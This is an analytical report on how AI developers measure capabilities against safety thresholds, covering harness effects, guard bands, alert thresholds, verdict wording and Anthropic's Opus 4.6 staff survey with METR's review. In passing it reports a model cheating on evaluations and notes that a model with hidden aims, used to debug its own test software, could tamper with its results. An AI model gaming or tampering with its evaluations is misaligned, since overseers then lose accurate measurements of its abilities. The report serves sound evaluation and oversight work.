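The set-up of a test can matter as much as its scoring. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored both 62.7% and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games whose rules and goals players have to work out for themselves. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, published both scores on the same day.

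The scores came from two harnesses, programs that connect a model to a test. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the Standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's own features to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and to condense long conversations. Astra evidently scores much lower without these features.

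ARC Prize also varied how much reasoning the model did. With the Standard harness, Astra scored 17.5% at low effort and 62.7% at maximum effort. With the Provider Adapter, every setting scored between 96.7% and 99.9%. The effect of effort depended on the harness, so a developer that changes one thing at a time can miss much of the method spread.

ARC Prize regards the two results as measuring different things. The Standard harness tests models from different companies under the same conditions, so it suits a regulator who wants to compare them. The Provider Adapter shows what a model can do with the features its developer built for it. That is usually more relevant to a safety threshold, because the model's users may have those features too. If a threshold were set at 80% on this test, Astra would exceed it with only one of the two harnesses.

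The set-up doesn't always make such a difference. When METR switched from its own testing software to a widely used alternative, it ran five models on the same tasks in both. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon rose from 122 to 164 minutes, while GPT-4o's fell from 9.2 to 6.0. On a newer set of tasks, the three models that METR compared had almost the same horizons in both. It would have been hard to predict from a description of the software that one switch would matter so much more than the other.

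### Ways to report method spread

A developer can choose one standard rule and publish the main alternatives beside it, as METR did for Sol. A fixed rule makes models comparable over time and keeps the developer from choosing the most convenient result after the test. The alternatives show whether the rule has stopped working. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* compares METR's figures to a bathroom scale that shows 130 pounds when you are barefoot and over 3,000 in boots. Results that differ this much are a reason to doubt the measurement.

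The drawback is that people tend to remember only the standard figure, even when it is a poor fit for the model. For instance, counting cheating as failure does little harm if a model rarely cheats, but it may have hidden a lot of Sol's real ability.

A bound such as "at least 16 hours" avoids false precision and may be all a decision-maker needs. But soon every new model may have a horizon of at least 16 hours, and then the bound won't show whether progress is speeding up. A developer could keep publishing a true statement while its models moved much closer to the threshold. Adding an upper limit helps when testers can justify one. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts Astra's horizon without written-out reasoning between 8 minutes and 1 hour, because the model had nearly reached the top of that task set too. This measure differs from METR's main one, but a range would work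 for either.

Psychologists have a more thorough approach called multiverse analysis, which Sara Steegen and colleagues proposed in 2016. Researchers list the reasonable options at each step of an analysis, run every combination and publish all the results. Three ways to treat cheating, three curves and two task sets would give 18 time horizons for one model. In a 2018 experiment, 29 teams used the same data to study whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. Twenty found a statistically significant effect and nine did not, so a reader of only one team's paper could not have known how much the result depended on that team's choices of analysis.

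METR's tests of different curves and task sets for Opus 4.6 come close to a small multiverse analysis. A multiverse analysis makes it harder to hide an inconvenient result and shows which choices matter. But someone still has to decide which options are reasonable, and a developer could choose analyses that all favour the same answer. And if 12 of 18 analyses put a model below a threshold, that doesn't mean there is a two-thirds chance that it is below, because several of them may share the same mistake.

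Cost is a further obstacle. Refitting a curve to stored results costs almost nothing, but changing the harness or effort level requires new test runs. Running Astra at six effort levels with two harnesses cost about $359,000, based on the costs that ARC Prize lists. A multiverse analysis is therefore likely to cover the choices that are cheap to vary and omit some of the most important ones.

Finally, testers can decline to give a number. METR publishes time horizons for public models only when it has an estimate it considers reliable, which prevents a bad figure from spreading without its caveats. But measurements are most likely to fail for the most capable models, which are the ones people most need to know about. When no figure appears, outsiders also can't tell whether the measurement failed or nobody has had time to make it. METR published its figures for Sol but said that it did not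 endorse them. That was better than withholding them, because readers could see that METR's best-known test had failed and that METR had used other evidence to reach its verdict on the Critical level.

For a report on a safety threshold, a fixed rule with alternatives is usually the best choice, provided that the developer includes every defensible alternative it knows of that would put the model on the other side of the threshold. Which alternatives would do that depends on where the threshold is. If it were 4 hours, the dispute about cheating would hardly matter, because all of METR's estimates for Sol and the lower ends of both intervals are above 4 hours. But at 167 hours, the treatment of cheating determines whether Sol is over the threshold.

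## Safety margins and early-warning lines

When measurement error makes it unclear which side of a threshold a model is on, the developer still has to decide how to treat the model. Inspectors face the same problem when they check a product against a legal limit, and metrologists have worked out rules for it. AI developers also use safety margins, but mainly to allow for improvements in their models before the next test.

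### Guard bands

Suppose the law allows a factory's waste water to contain at most 10 nanograms of mercury per litre. An inspector measures 9.9, with a standard uncertainty (roughly, the typical size of the error) of 0.5. The reading is within the limit, but there is about a 42% chance that the true concentration exceeds it.

The international guide for such cases is OIML's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012), also known as JCGM 106. It starts from a decision rule, which documents how the inspector will account for measurement uncertainty. Under the simplest rule, simple acceptance, the inspector passes anything that measures within the limit. Passing an item that measures right at the limit is then a mistake about half the time, so people who use this rule usually also cap the uncertainty. UKAS's *Decision rules and statements of conformity* (2023), guidance from Britain's national accreditation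 body, explains why simple acceptance on its own is not a valid decision rule. A developer that reports "60 against a threshold of 80, so we are below it" is using simple acceptance.

Guarded acceptance is stricter. The inspector subtracts a margin, the guard band, from the limit and passes only what measures below the result:

accept if measured value ≤ limit − g, where g = k × u

Here u is the standard uncertainty, and k depends on how sure the inspector wants to be. If the errors follow a bell curve, a k of 1.64 means anything that passes has at least a 95% chance of really being within the limit.

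In the invented example from the start of this report, a model completes 60 of 100 tasks and the threshold is 80. At that score, a 100-task test has a sampling error of about 5 points. With u = 5 and k = 1.64, the guard band is 8.2 points, so the acceptance line is about 72 and the model passes easily with its score of 60.

But that u leaves out method spread. Suppose the developer thinks its choice of prompt, scoring rule and tasks adds 15 points of uncertainty. Independent uncertainties combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, so the total is √(5² + 15²), or about 15.8. The guard band grows to 26 points and the acceptance line falls to about 54, so the same model with the same score now fails.

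| Required chance that the model is below 80 | k | Highest passing score if u = 5 | Highest passing score if u = 15.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.84 | 75.8 | 66.7 |
| 90% | 1.28 | 73.6 | 59.8 |
| 95% | 1.64 | 71.8 | 54.1 |
| 99% | 2.33 | 68.4 | 43.2 |

The model passes at every confidence level in the table with the smaller uncertainty, but with the larger one it passes only if the developer accepts a one-in-five chance of being wrong at the line.

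The guard band can also go on the other side of the limit. In an example from the guide, police want to be 99.9% sure that a driver was speeding before they issue a ticket. The limit is 100 km/h and the radar has an uncertainty of 2%, so they should act only on readings of 107 km/h or more. This is called guarded rejection, and it gives the driver the benefit of the doubt.

A developer that strengthens its safeguards only after clear proof that its model has crossed the threshold may never get that proof. With an uncertainty of 15.8 points, 95% confidence would require a score of 106 on a test that stops at 100, so even a model that completed every task wouldn't trigger the safeguards.

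### What the calculation assumes

The guide's method applies when a single quantity has essentially one true value and the limit is fixed. A model's score may not have one true value, and the limit in the example could be 80 or 90, depending on how much time the human specialists had for the test.

The inspector must also correct every known systematic error before calculating the guard band. If a better prompt is known to raise the model's score from 60 to 68, the developer should start from 68. The developer should not treat the eight-point difference as random error, because poor elicitation nearly always makes a model look weaker than it is.

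The guard band in the example also ignores anything known before the test. If the developer's last three models scored 20, 40 and 60, a score of 60 for the next model is more likely to be an underestimate than a score of 80 would be. The guide gives a method for including such knowledge using Bayes' theorem, but somebody has to decide how far to trust the trend.

The 15 points require the most judgement, because repeated tests can show how much a score varies by chance, but nobody can draw a random sample of methods. The five versions of the invented test (the original, the better prompt, the two other scoring rules and the corrected task set) gave scores of 60, 68, 72, 49 and 75, with a standard deviation of about 10.5. If every value between 49 and 75 is equally plausible, the standard uncertainty is 7.5. A developer that suspects it has missed some important methods might choose 15 or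 more.

At 95% confidence, the model passes if the method uncertainty is below about 11 points and fails otherwise. The same five scores can therefore support either verdict, but the calculation narrows the dispute between the developer and its critics to whether the method uncertainty is above or below 11 points.

### Google DeepMind's alert thresholds

A guard band allows for errors in today's measurement, but a developer also needs time to prepare safeguards, and its models improve between tests. In the example, they gain about 5 points a month, so if the next test is three months away, a model could gain 15 points by then. Subtracting these 15 points and the guard band of 8 from the threshold of 80 gives a warning line of 57, which the model has already passed. With six months between tests, the line would be 42.

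Google DeepMind (2024) promised to run early-warning evaluations often enough to know that a model was approaching a Critical Capability Level before it got there. Version 2.0 of its framework, from February 2025, added the term "alert threshold" for the evaluation result that triggers the warning.

In the current version of its framework, Google sets alert thresholds to flag that a model may reach a critical level before the next full assessment. It can base them on test scores, expert opinion and other information. The framework describes a safety buffer between the alert threshold and the critical level but does not give its size.

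Google does a full assessment before it first releases a new frontier model. Later versions get one only if they are materially more capable and the improvement could undermine the case that their risks are acceptable. Google may check this with a lighter set of early-warning tests. The size of the buffer therefore matters most for models that Google keeps improving after release.

When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google assesses how close it is to the critical level, with outside experts if needed, and draws up a response plan. In most cases the plan focuses on stronger safeguards. But if Google judges that the risk is acceptable and the model is still far from the critical level, it may move the alert threshold instead. If progress is so fast that the buffer between the two has become too small, Google may also adjust the threshold or test more often.

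Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks in 2025 but not the critical level, according to Google's reports on the model. Google responded by testing more often and speeding up work on safeguards. Gemini 3 Pro, released that November, had the same result. It solved nearly all the hard challenges in Google's older set of cyber tests but completed none from start to finish in a newer, harder set.

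Google was right to build harder tests. But the two models received the same verdict, even though Gemini 3 Pro did much better on the older challenges. Once a model reaches the alert threshold, the alert no longer shows how much of the buffer is left. Google could fix this by publishing a second alert threshold closer to the critical level, or its estimate of the remaining distance.

By autumn 2026, Google had released Gemini 4 Argon, at first only to trusted cyber defenders because of the model's cyber abilities, according to The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Argon, Google’s new AI model*.

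For automated research, Google's evidence includes the pace of its own research. Google concluded in its safety report on Argon that AI was automating some parts of this research but not significantly accelerating it from end to end. This evidence is more realistic than a benchmark, but it comes late, because the models responsible are already in use by the time Google's research has clearly sped up.

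### Anthropic's sixfold buffer

Anthropic once set a numerical safety buffer. Its first policy, from September 2023, called for new tests whenever a model's effective compute had grown fourfold, and at least every three months. The tests were meant to trigger a warning while a model would still need six times as much effective compute to reach the dangerous ability. If a model narrowly avoided the warning, its effective compute could then grow fourfold before the next test, and it would still need 1.5 times as much to reach that ability.

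To build such a test, Anthropic had to know what a model with a sixth of the necessary effective compute would score. A sixfold increase is about 2.6 doublings. If each doubling adds 8 points to the score in the invented example, the alarm should be set at 59, and a model that scores 60 triggers it. If each doubling adds 5 points, the alarm should be set at 67, and the same model doesn't trigger it. If the ability appears suddenly, the test may not give a warning at any score.

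In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had not designed its tests in one area to establish the sixfold buffer. It said its techniques "aren't capable of giving confident buffer predictions", so it had relied on observation and "rough predictions". Anthropic considered the risk minimal because abilities were improving fairly smoothly as models grew, but it warned that it might need quantitative predictions later.

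Anthropic's new policy asked for informal forecasts of how much further training and better elicitation would raise test results before the next full round of testing. Anthropic also lengthened the interval between rounds from three months to six, because testers are worse at eliciting a model's abilities when they are rushed. It had finished its latest round three days late to avoid rushing.

Both changes are understandable, but together they left a longer wait between scheduled tests and no stated margin to cover it. The same policy put average growth in effective compute at 35× a year. At that rate, a sixfold buffer lasts almost exactly six months, so the old buffer would have been used up by the next scheduled test. However, the new policy also required a test after a fourfold increase in effective compute, which would normally come sooner.

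The assumption of smooth improvement has not fully held either. Claude Mythos Preview's jump above Anthropic's trend line equaled about five months of progress at the earlier pace. An index of general ability doesn't measure how much closer the model came to any particular danger, but a jump of that size could use up most of a six-month buffer at once.

### Do margins hide judgement?

A guard band of 8.2 points depends on the uncertainty and on k, and both involve choices. Whoever picks k has to decide how much worse it is to miss a crossing than to raise a false alarm. Demanding 95% confidence makes sense if a missed crossing is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, and 99% if it is 99 times as bad. For this reason, OIML treats the placing of acceptance limits as a business or policy decision.

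Few developers have explained how they make this trade-off. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave all twelve companies it assessed less than 25% for defining how much risk they would tolerate. A margin chosen without defining this could be far too small, yet look trustworthy because it is stated precisely. For example, Anthropic's policy included the sixfold buffer for a year, although at least some of the tests behind it couldn't support it.

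A developer that leaves out the margin is still making a judgement. If it compares 60 with 80 and declares its model safe, it has in effect set the margin to zero. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) argues that thresholds should be quantitative and still account for uncertainty, so that people know when they are approaching one. It recommends Bayesian networks, which break a risk into linked probabilities that people can inspect and update one at a time.

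For most reports, it would help a lot if the developer simply published the measured score, the sampling error, k, and its allowance for method with the reasons for it. A critic who thinks the allowance should be 8 points instead of 15 could then work out that the model passes. Nobody can do this with Google's buffer, and a review titled *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* criticises the framework for still relying on internal judgement with limited outside accountability.

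A single figure for the safety margin is worth publishing only if the developer can defend it. Otherwise, it would be more honest to report a range of possible margins and the verdict under each.

### When the alarm goes off

Because an early-warning line sits below the threshold, a model that reaches it usually hasn't reached the threshold. The developer can therefore nearly always argue, often correctly, that reaching the line doesn't yet require any burdensome action. But it may make the same argument about each new model until one of them is over the threshold.

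Google's rules allow for this. Under version 1.0 of Google DeepMind's framework, if a model reached an alert threshold before safeguards were ready, Google would pause development or deployment, or take other measures such as running more precise tests. The current version allows Google to move the alert threshold. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that some companies had weakened their commitments without clear justification. It also found that when a company doesn't publish a log of its changes, outsiders can't easily tell such weakening from legitimate adaptation.

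Following up an alarm with a better test is normal practice in other fields. Food inspectors screen animals for nandrolone, a banned steroid that also occurs naturally in some of them. In an example from the metrology guide, the limit is 2.00 micrograms per litre, and the laboratory adds a guard band of 0.37. A sample that measures 2.37 or more is only "suspect" and goes to a confirmation test. The inspectors know in advance that this test will follow, so they can't invent one to clear a particular sample.

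Repeating the same kind of test until a model passes erodes the safety margin, because each retest gives the model another chance to pass by luck. If a model's true score is 80, the acceptance line is 71.8, and the uncertainty is 5, the model has a 5% chance of passing a single test. If the developer retests after a failure and accepts any pass, the chance rises to almost 10% with two independent tests and 14% with three.

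To avoid this, the developer can choose the confirmation test before it sees the alarm and retest some models that passed. It can also apply a revised alert threshold only to later models, so that the model that set off the alarm still gets the planned response.

If every alarm halted development for months, false alarms would lead developers to set their alert thresholds too high to be useful. It makes more sense for the early steps to be automatic and cause little disruption, such as more frequent testing or an outside review, and to save the more disruptive steps for a model that is closer to the safety threshold. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, describes a version of this. Many developers may fix in advance an increase in performance or a period of time that triggers a fuller assessment, however far away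 the threshold seems. Because the trigger doesn't depend on the developer's estimate of the distance, an overoptimistic estimate can't delay the assessment.

The Forum also suggests leaving a margin for better elicitation or putting an expiry date on test results, because users may find new ways to bring out a model's abilities months after its release. A developer could then have to act on an earlier warning, or issue a new one, even if it hasn't trained a new model.

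Anthropic took an early step of this kind when it released Claude Opus 4.5. Ruling out that a model had crossed its automated-research threshold was becoming harder without relying on assessments "more subjective than we would like". Anthropic therefore committed to writing a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. When it released Opus 4.6 in February 2026, it concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold but still published the report.

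## What "ruled out", "cannot rule out" and "crossed" claim

A developer can apply safeguards to a model that it thinks is probably below a threshold. For example, Anthropic published a sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6, although its policy required one only for models over the automated-research threshold. But developers use the same few phrases to announce what they believe and what they will do, so readers have to work out which one a phrase refers to.

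| Verdict | What the developer claims | What it has to show |
|---|---|---|
| Ruled out | The model lacks the ability | The model failed a test that any model with the ability would have passed, and the testers really tried to make it succeed |
| Cannot rule out | The evidence doesn't settle the matter | Only that the tests leave room for doubt |
| Treated as crossed, as a precaution | Nothing definite about the ability | That the safeguards are in place |
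| Crossed | The model has the ability | The model doing the thing in question, or strong evidence that it could |

Who bears the burden of proof depends on the developer's rule for applying safeguards. If the developer must apply them unless it can rule out that its model has crossed the threshold, it has to prove that the model is below the threshold, and doubt leads to more protection. If it must apply them only once a crossing is certain, anyone who is worried has to prove that the model has crossed, and doubt triggers no safeguards. "We cannot rule it out" therefore commits a developer to adding safeguards only under the first rule.

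Few tests can support both "ruled out" and "crossed". Two of Anthropic's virology tasks come close, because Anthropic set two cutoffs for them in advance. A score below 50% counts towards ruling out the need for its third level of safeguards (AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3), a score above 80% counts as a sign that the model needs them, and anything in between calls for more testing. The system card for Opus 4.6 reports that the model's best scores were 79% on one task and 90% on the other.

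Most tests have only the lower line. For example, Anthropic has a set of small research tasks that any entry-level researcher should be able to do. A model that scores below 0.6 can't replace such a researcher, but a model that scores above 0.6 might still be very bad at a real research job. Opus 4.6 scored 0.61. A test like this is useful until a model passes it, and then it provides almost no evidence either way. So as models improve, a developer that doesn't keep building harder tests will say "cannot rule out" more often.

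### A capable model or a weak test

In the invented example from earlier sections, the threshold is a score of 80. Suppose the developer rules out the threshold only when it is 95% sure that the model is below 80, and that the test result is all it knows about the model. The table shows three models for which the developer can't rule out the threshold.

| Measured score | Standard uncertainty | Chance that the true score is 80 or more |
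|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20 | 7% |
| 77 | 5 | 27% |
| 95 | 5 | Over 99% |

"We cannot rule out that the model has reached the threshold" is true of all three models. The model that scored 50 probably isn't dangerous, and its developer mainly needs a better test. If the developer cut the uncertainty to 5 and the score stayed the same, it could easily rule out that the model has reached the threshold. The model that scored 77 is close to the threshold and may well still be close after better testing. A developer that says only "cannot rule out" about the model that scored 95 is understating what it knows.

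A developer could remove the ambiguity by adding a sentence that says whether the model did well on good tests or the tests were too poor to tell. Stating what result would have let the developer rule the threshold out would also help. If no result would have, readers learn nothing about the model from "cannot rule out".

### OpenAI's four designations

OpenAI first used a precautionary verdict in July 2025, when it launched ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and carry out tasks. It treated the model as having High capability in biology and chemistry, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. In February 2026 it did the same for cybersecurity with GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model.

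The wording has stayed careful. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) still refers to the February model as the first one "we treated as High capability" in cybersecurity, but describes Astra as the first that OpenAI is "designating" as Critical. Treating a model as High is a decision about safeguards, while designating it Critical is a claim about the model. I doubt that many readers of the announcements noticed the difference.

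OpenAI reached the Critical designation in two steps. On 7 August 2026, it announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra. It had reached this conclusion the night before, based on a few days of preliminary tests and expert opinion, and it published no scores. It described the results as strong, which suggests a capable model rather than a weak test, but outsiders could not check this.

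A model reaches OpenAI's Critical level in cybersecurity if, without a person guiding it, it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems" or devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal. On 1 September, 25 days after the first announcement, OpenAI applied the same definition to new evidence and said that Astra met the threshold.

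Some of the new evidence was benchmark scores, which were less convincing than they looked. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws in V8 (the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript) into working attacks. But OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that Astra may have seen some of the flaws in training. On one task it failed to exploit the flaw it was given and used a different one it recalled instead. OpenAI therefore put together a new set of 20 flaws that had only recently become public. Astra did much better on these than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also found and used two previously unknown flaws.

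The stronger evidence came from tests on real products. OpenAI's experts gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser and told it to break in. They supervised for safety but weren't allowed to offer ideas or steer the research. After 29 hours Astra had a working attack, but the experts then noticed that this copy of the browser lacked some of its usual protections. They asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. In a separate test, Astra took less than 12 hours to go from an ordinary user's account to full control of a hardened operating system.

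When a threshold describes something a model can do, watching the model do it is much better evidence than a score. Once a model has broken into a browser, nobody needs to argue about elicitation or sampling error. A failure would have been far harder to interpret, because the model might have been underperforming or had too few attempts.

Even so, OpenAI had to use some judgement, because one browser and one operating system are not obviously "many" systems. Irregular, a security company that tested Astra for OpenAI, reported that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, against 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. They included attacks on browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. Someone who read the definition strictly could have argued in September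 that OpenAI still couldn't claim more than "cannot rule out".

I think OpenAI made the right call, since a model that can do this much is dangerous whether or not it satisfies every adjective in the definition. The dispute would also have had little practical effect, because OpenAI had already applied most of the restrictions in August, including isolated testing environments and extra protection for the model's weights. In September, along with the more alarming verdict about the model, OpenAI said its safeguards were now good enough for release, and it began releasing Astra two days later.

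### When Anthropic takes precautions

Anthropic made a similar move before OpenAI. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards because it could no longer clearly rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make weapons of mass destruction. It did not claim that the model had definitely crossed that threshold. It has continued to treat its leading models as having this first level of chemical and biological capability, and by the time of Opus 4.6 it attributed the safeguards to the model's "demonstrated capabilities".

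A developer that has the safeguards ready can take this kind of precaution and protect the model without first settling a borderline test result. It can't do the same for the next threshold up, because the safeguards for that threshold aren't ready. Anthropic still had to decide whether Opus 4.6 had reached the higher level, which concerned more capable weapons-makers, and it found the answer "less clear" than it would have liked.

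One of the tests for that level shows that a developer can move the line while it is deciding. Anthropic asked experts to write laboratory protocols with the model's help, and graders counted critical failures out of a possible 18. A critical failure is a mistake serious enough to make a protocol fail. Anthropic originally said an average below 4.5 would be an important warning sign. For Opus 4.6, it lowered the line to 1.8 after consulting experts, because it thought 1.8 better reflected the difficulties people would face in a real laboratory.

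The change made no difference this time, because the group using Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6 failures, but it could easily matter later. Groups using Claude Opus 4 averaged 8.4 failures, and groups using Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6. Another drop of that size, from 5.6, would bring the average to 2.8, which is past the old line but well short of the new one. The comparison between models is rough, since the groups had two days with Opus 4, four with Opus 4.5 and three with Opus 4.6.

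### Sixteen employees and Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic found it even harder to reach a verdict on automated research. At the time, a model would cross the threshold if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. Anthropic had built a series of tests to rule this out, but Opus 4.6 passed most of them. Anthropic said the tests no longer provided useful evidence and that it would probably stop using them.

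On one task, Opus 4.6 had to make a piece of low-level code run faster. Anthropic estimated that a 300-fold speed-up would take a human expert about 40 hours. The model managed 190-fold at best with the standard software around it, and 427-fold with an experimental version of that software. Anthropic took this as a sign that its tools, and not only the model's own limits, were holding the model back. It is hard to rule out a capability in that situation, because someone may soon improve the tools.

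The test results were also inconsistent. Opus 4.6 passed most tests for the higher level but narrowly failed one for the lower level, solving an average of 21.24 out of 45 software problems when the pass mark was 22.5.

Anthropic had little other evidence left, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its technical staff. It asked them whether three months of work on the software and tools around Opus 4.6 could make the model a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher. Eleven said this was unlikely, three said it was likely, and two said the model could already do the job.

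Anthropic then contacted those five people, but not the other eleven. Some of the five had given inconsistent answers, such as saying that the model could replace a researcher but couldn't handle a week-long task even with human help. According to Anthropic, all five either had had an easier or different threshold in mind or became more pessimistic on reflection. The system card reports the final result as 0 out of 16.

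It was reasonable to ask about inconsistent answers, but only people who had given the alarming answer got a chance to revise it. Some of the eleven might also have misread the question, or might have changed their minds after a conversation, and any such errors stayed in the data. Anthropic could have avoided this by following up with everyone or with a few people chosen at random from each side.

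The options were also very coarse. The most reassuring was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so an employee who thought the chance was 2% would have ticked the same box as one who thought it was 45%. If sixteen people had all believed 45%, the result would have been 0 out of 16, and Anthropic would have ruled out a threshold that its staff thought the model had a 45% chance of reaching within three months.

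A sample of 16 people is also too small to show much about a whole company. If one in ten of Anthropic's technical staff had believed that the model could do the job, a random sample of 16 would have included none of them about 19% of the time. Anthropic did improve on its earlier surveys in one way, by deliberately including people from general research and infrastructure. It had previously asked mostly heavy users of its models, whose work may be unusually easy to automate.

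Anthropic called the rule-out "more tenuous than for any previous model" and said it was in a "gray zone" where the distance to the threshold was unclear. Its other evidence included real research tasks that Opus 4.6 had failed and that an entry-level researcher would have found straightforward. It also saw a high probability that models would cross the threshold in the near future. This reads much more like "cannot rule out" than "ruled out", and its precautionary report fits that reading. But the formal verdict was that the model did not cross the threshold, and people who saw only the verdict would have missed nearly all of this.

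### METR's review

Anthropic's February 2026 risk report repeated the argument and concluded more broadly that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 or a weaker Anthropic model automating research in any field was very low. Anthropic asked METR to review this section, and METR (2026) published its review in May. METR agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence in the report inadequate to establish it. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on that evidence alone.

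METR mostly criticized the survey, objecting to its 50% option, small sample and framing. The survey was called "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey", and staff read at the start that it was one of the main inputs for ruling the next safety level out or in. The key question was in a table about abilities "that we don't expect to see" within three months. METR thought this framing could nudge people towards understating the model's abilities. It had only summaries of the five follow-up conversations, but saw no reason to think that anyone had come under strong pressure.

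METR also found a mistake in Anthropic's report, which said that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. In correspondence, Anthropic disclosed that one of the five had never directly answered the question, even after the follow-up. Anthropic considered it clear that this person had been "answering something different". METR replied that an accurate summary would be that fifteen people put the chance below 50% and one didn't answer. One missing answer barely changes the statistics, but the report had claimed unanimity when one participant hadn't directly answered.

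METR also raised two objections that were not about the survey. Anthropic had used AI research as an early warning for automation in every other field, and METR thought this was probably right but wanted an argument for it. METR was also uncertain whether ruling out full automation was enough to call the risk low, since research could speed up dramatically without being fully automated.

METR agreed with the conclusion because it had its own test results for Opus 4.6, and because the model had by then been in public use for months without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field of science. Private information from Anthropic, including examples of the model's mistakes, also helped, but METR says it would still have needed the outside evidence.

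The months of uneventful public use support the conclusion better than they support the original decision to release the model, because Anthropic didn't have that evidence when it decided. If a developer releases a model on a weak argument and nothing goes wrong, the model was probably safe, but the next decision needs a better argument. METR's review is unusually useful because METR assessed the conclusion separately from the argument for release, whereas a simple "we agree" would have hidden the weakness in that argument.

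METR recommended that future surveys include an option such as "very unlikely (<1% chance)", or let people enter any percentage. It also asked for more respondents, neutral wording and a description of how long each person had used the model. Beyond surveys, it suggested tracking the efficiency of algorithms and the amount spent on inputs to AI research, which might reveal a change earlier. Anthropic followed this approach to a small extent in its survey about Claude Mythos Preview, leaving the less reassuring answers unchanged.

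### Who makes the call

Senior managers make the decision at both companies. According to OpenAI's framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, the company's leaders can approve or reject it, and a board committee oversees them. At Anthropic, specialist teams report on the model's capabilities, a separate internal team criticises the report, and the Responsible Scaling Officer and the chief executive make the final decision.

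The people who decide the verdict have an interest in it. A verdict of "ruled out" spares the company delay and expense. The company also has some incentive to reach the opposite verdict, because announcing that a model is dangerously good at hacking tells customers that it is very good at programming. Neither interest means that a particular verdict is wrong. But these interests matter most when the evidence leaves room for judgement, as it did with Opus 4.6, because outsiders then have to trust the judge more.

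Another conflict of interest arose because Anthropic, under time pressure, used Opus 4.6 extensively to debug the software that was testing the model. A model with hidden aims could in principle have tampered with its own results. Anthropic didn't think this was a significant risk, because it had found no sign of such aims, but it warned that teams in a hurry may accept code they don't fully understand.

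Outside review is the obvious remedy, and Anthropic has used it more than once. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), it supplied redacted and unredacted drafts. It also gave METR (2026) an unredacted copy of the sabotage report on Opus 4.6. For the February risk report, METR received a private supplement with the survey questions, details of the follow-ups and some results from Anthropic's internal monitoring. The mistake about the missing answer came to light only because of this access, since the public report gave no reason to suspect it.

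METR got access on the condition that Anthropic could redact sensitive information and veto publication. METR could say where Anthropic had made redactions, and in this case Anthropic made none. METR said Anthropic had the veto because the process was still a pilot, and that in future METR wants to limit such rights to redactions. OpenAI had similar power over METR's assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol.

A veto is less dangerous if people would notice its use. Anthropic let METR say publicly throughout that a review was under way, so a review that never appeared would have raised questions. A reviewer might still soften its criticism to protect its future access, and readers can't observe that. The best evidence that METR didn't do so is its review, in which it concluded that Anthropic's main argument didn't work, even though Anthropic had a veto.

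Anthropic saw a list of METR's disagreements in March and a draft in April, well before publication. METR then published two versions, one about the report as it stood and one that assumed Anthropic would make the corrections it had promised. The second version omits the complaint about the miscounted answer. METR sensibly told readers to refer to the original, since otherwise Anthropic's mistake would have gone unrecorded because it had seen the criticism early.

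METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, also follows a good practice. It begins by stating that the companies' redactions removed nothing important to METR's conclusions, except where the report says otherwise. Readers can't see the redacted material, but they at least know whether the argument depends on it.

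Since April 2026, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has had the power to approve the company's choice of reviewer and to request a review itself. This gives a say to a body that isn't responsible for the release schedule. thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, noted that the Trust had not requested a review of the August report and thought it should request one next time. METR did review part of that report, but Anthropic can more easily discontinue reviews that it arranges itself.

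### How readers take ranges and hedges

Companies may prefer a short verdict to a range of probabilities because they worry that people will trust them less if they admit uncertainty. Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues (2020) tested this in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*. They ran five experiments with 5,780 people, including a repeat with a national sample and a trial on the BBC News website. Participants read about topics such as immigration and global warming. Some saw only a figure, some saw it with a numerical range, and others saw it with a statement that the true figure might be higher or lower.

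People noticed the uncertainty when they were told about it, but their trust in the numbers and in the source fell only slightly, and mostly when the uncertainty was expressed in words rather than as a numerical range. If this carries over to AI, a developer would lose less trust by writing "we think there is a 10–30% chance" than by writing that it can't be sure. It may not fully carry over, because the participants read about official statistics, not a company's account of its own product.

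Words also leave more room for misunderstanding, even when they are officially defined. "Cannot rule out" has no official definition, but the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) defines its verbal terms, so that "very likely" means a probability of at least 90%. *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* (Budescu et al., 2014) found that readers in 24 countries consistently took such terms to mean something closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Their readings were closer to the intended meaning when the numbers appeared beside the words.

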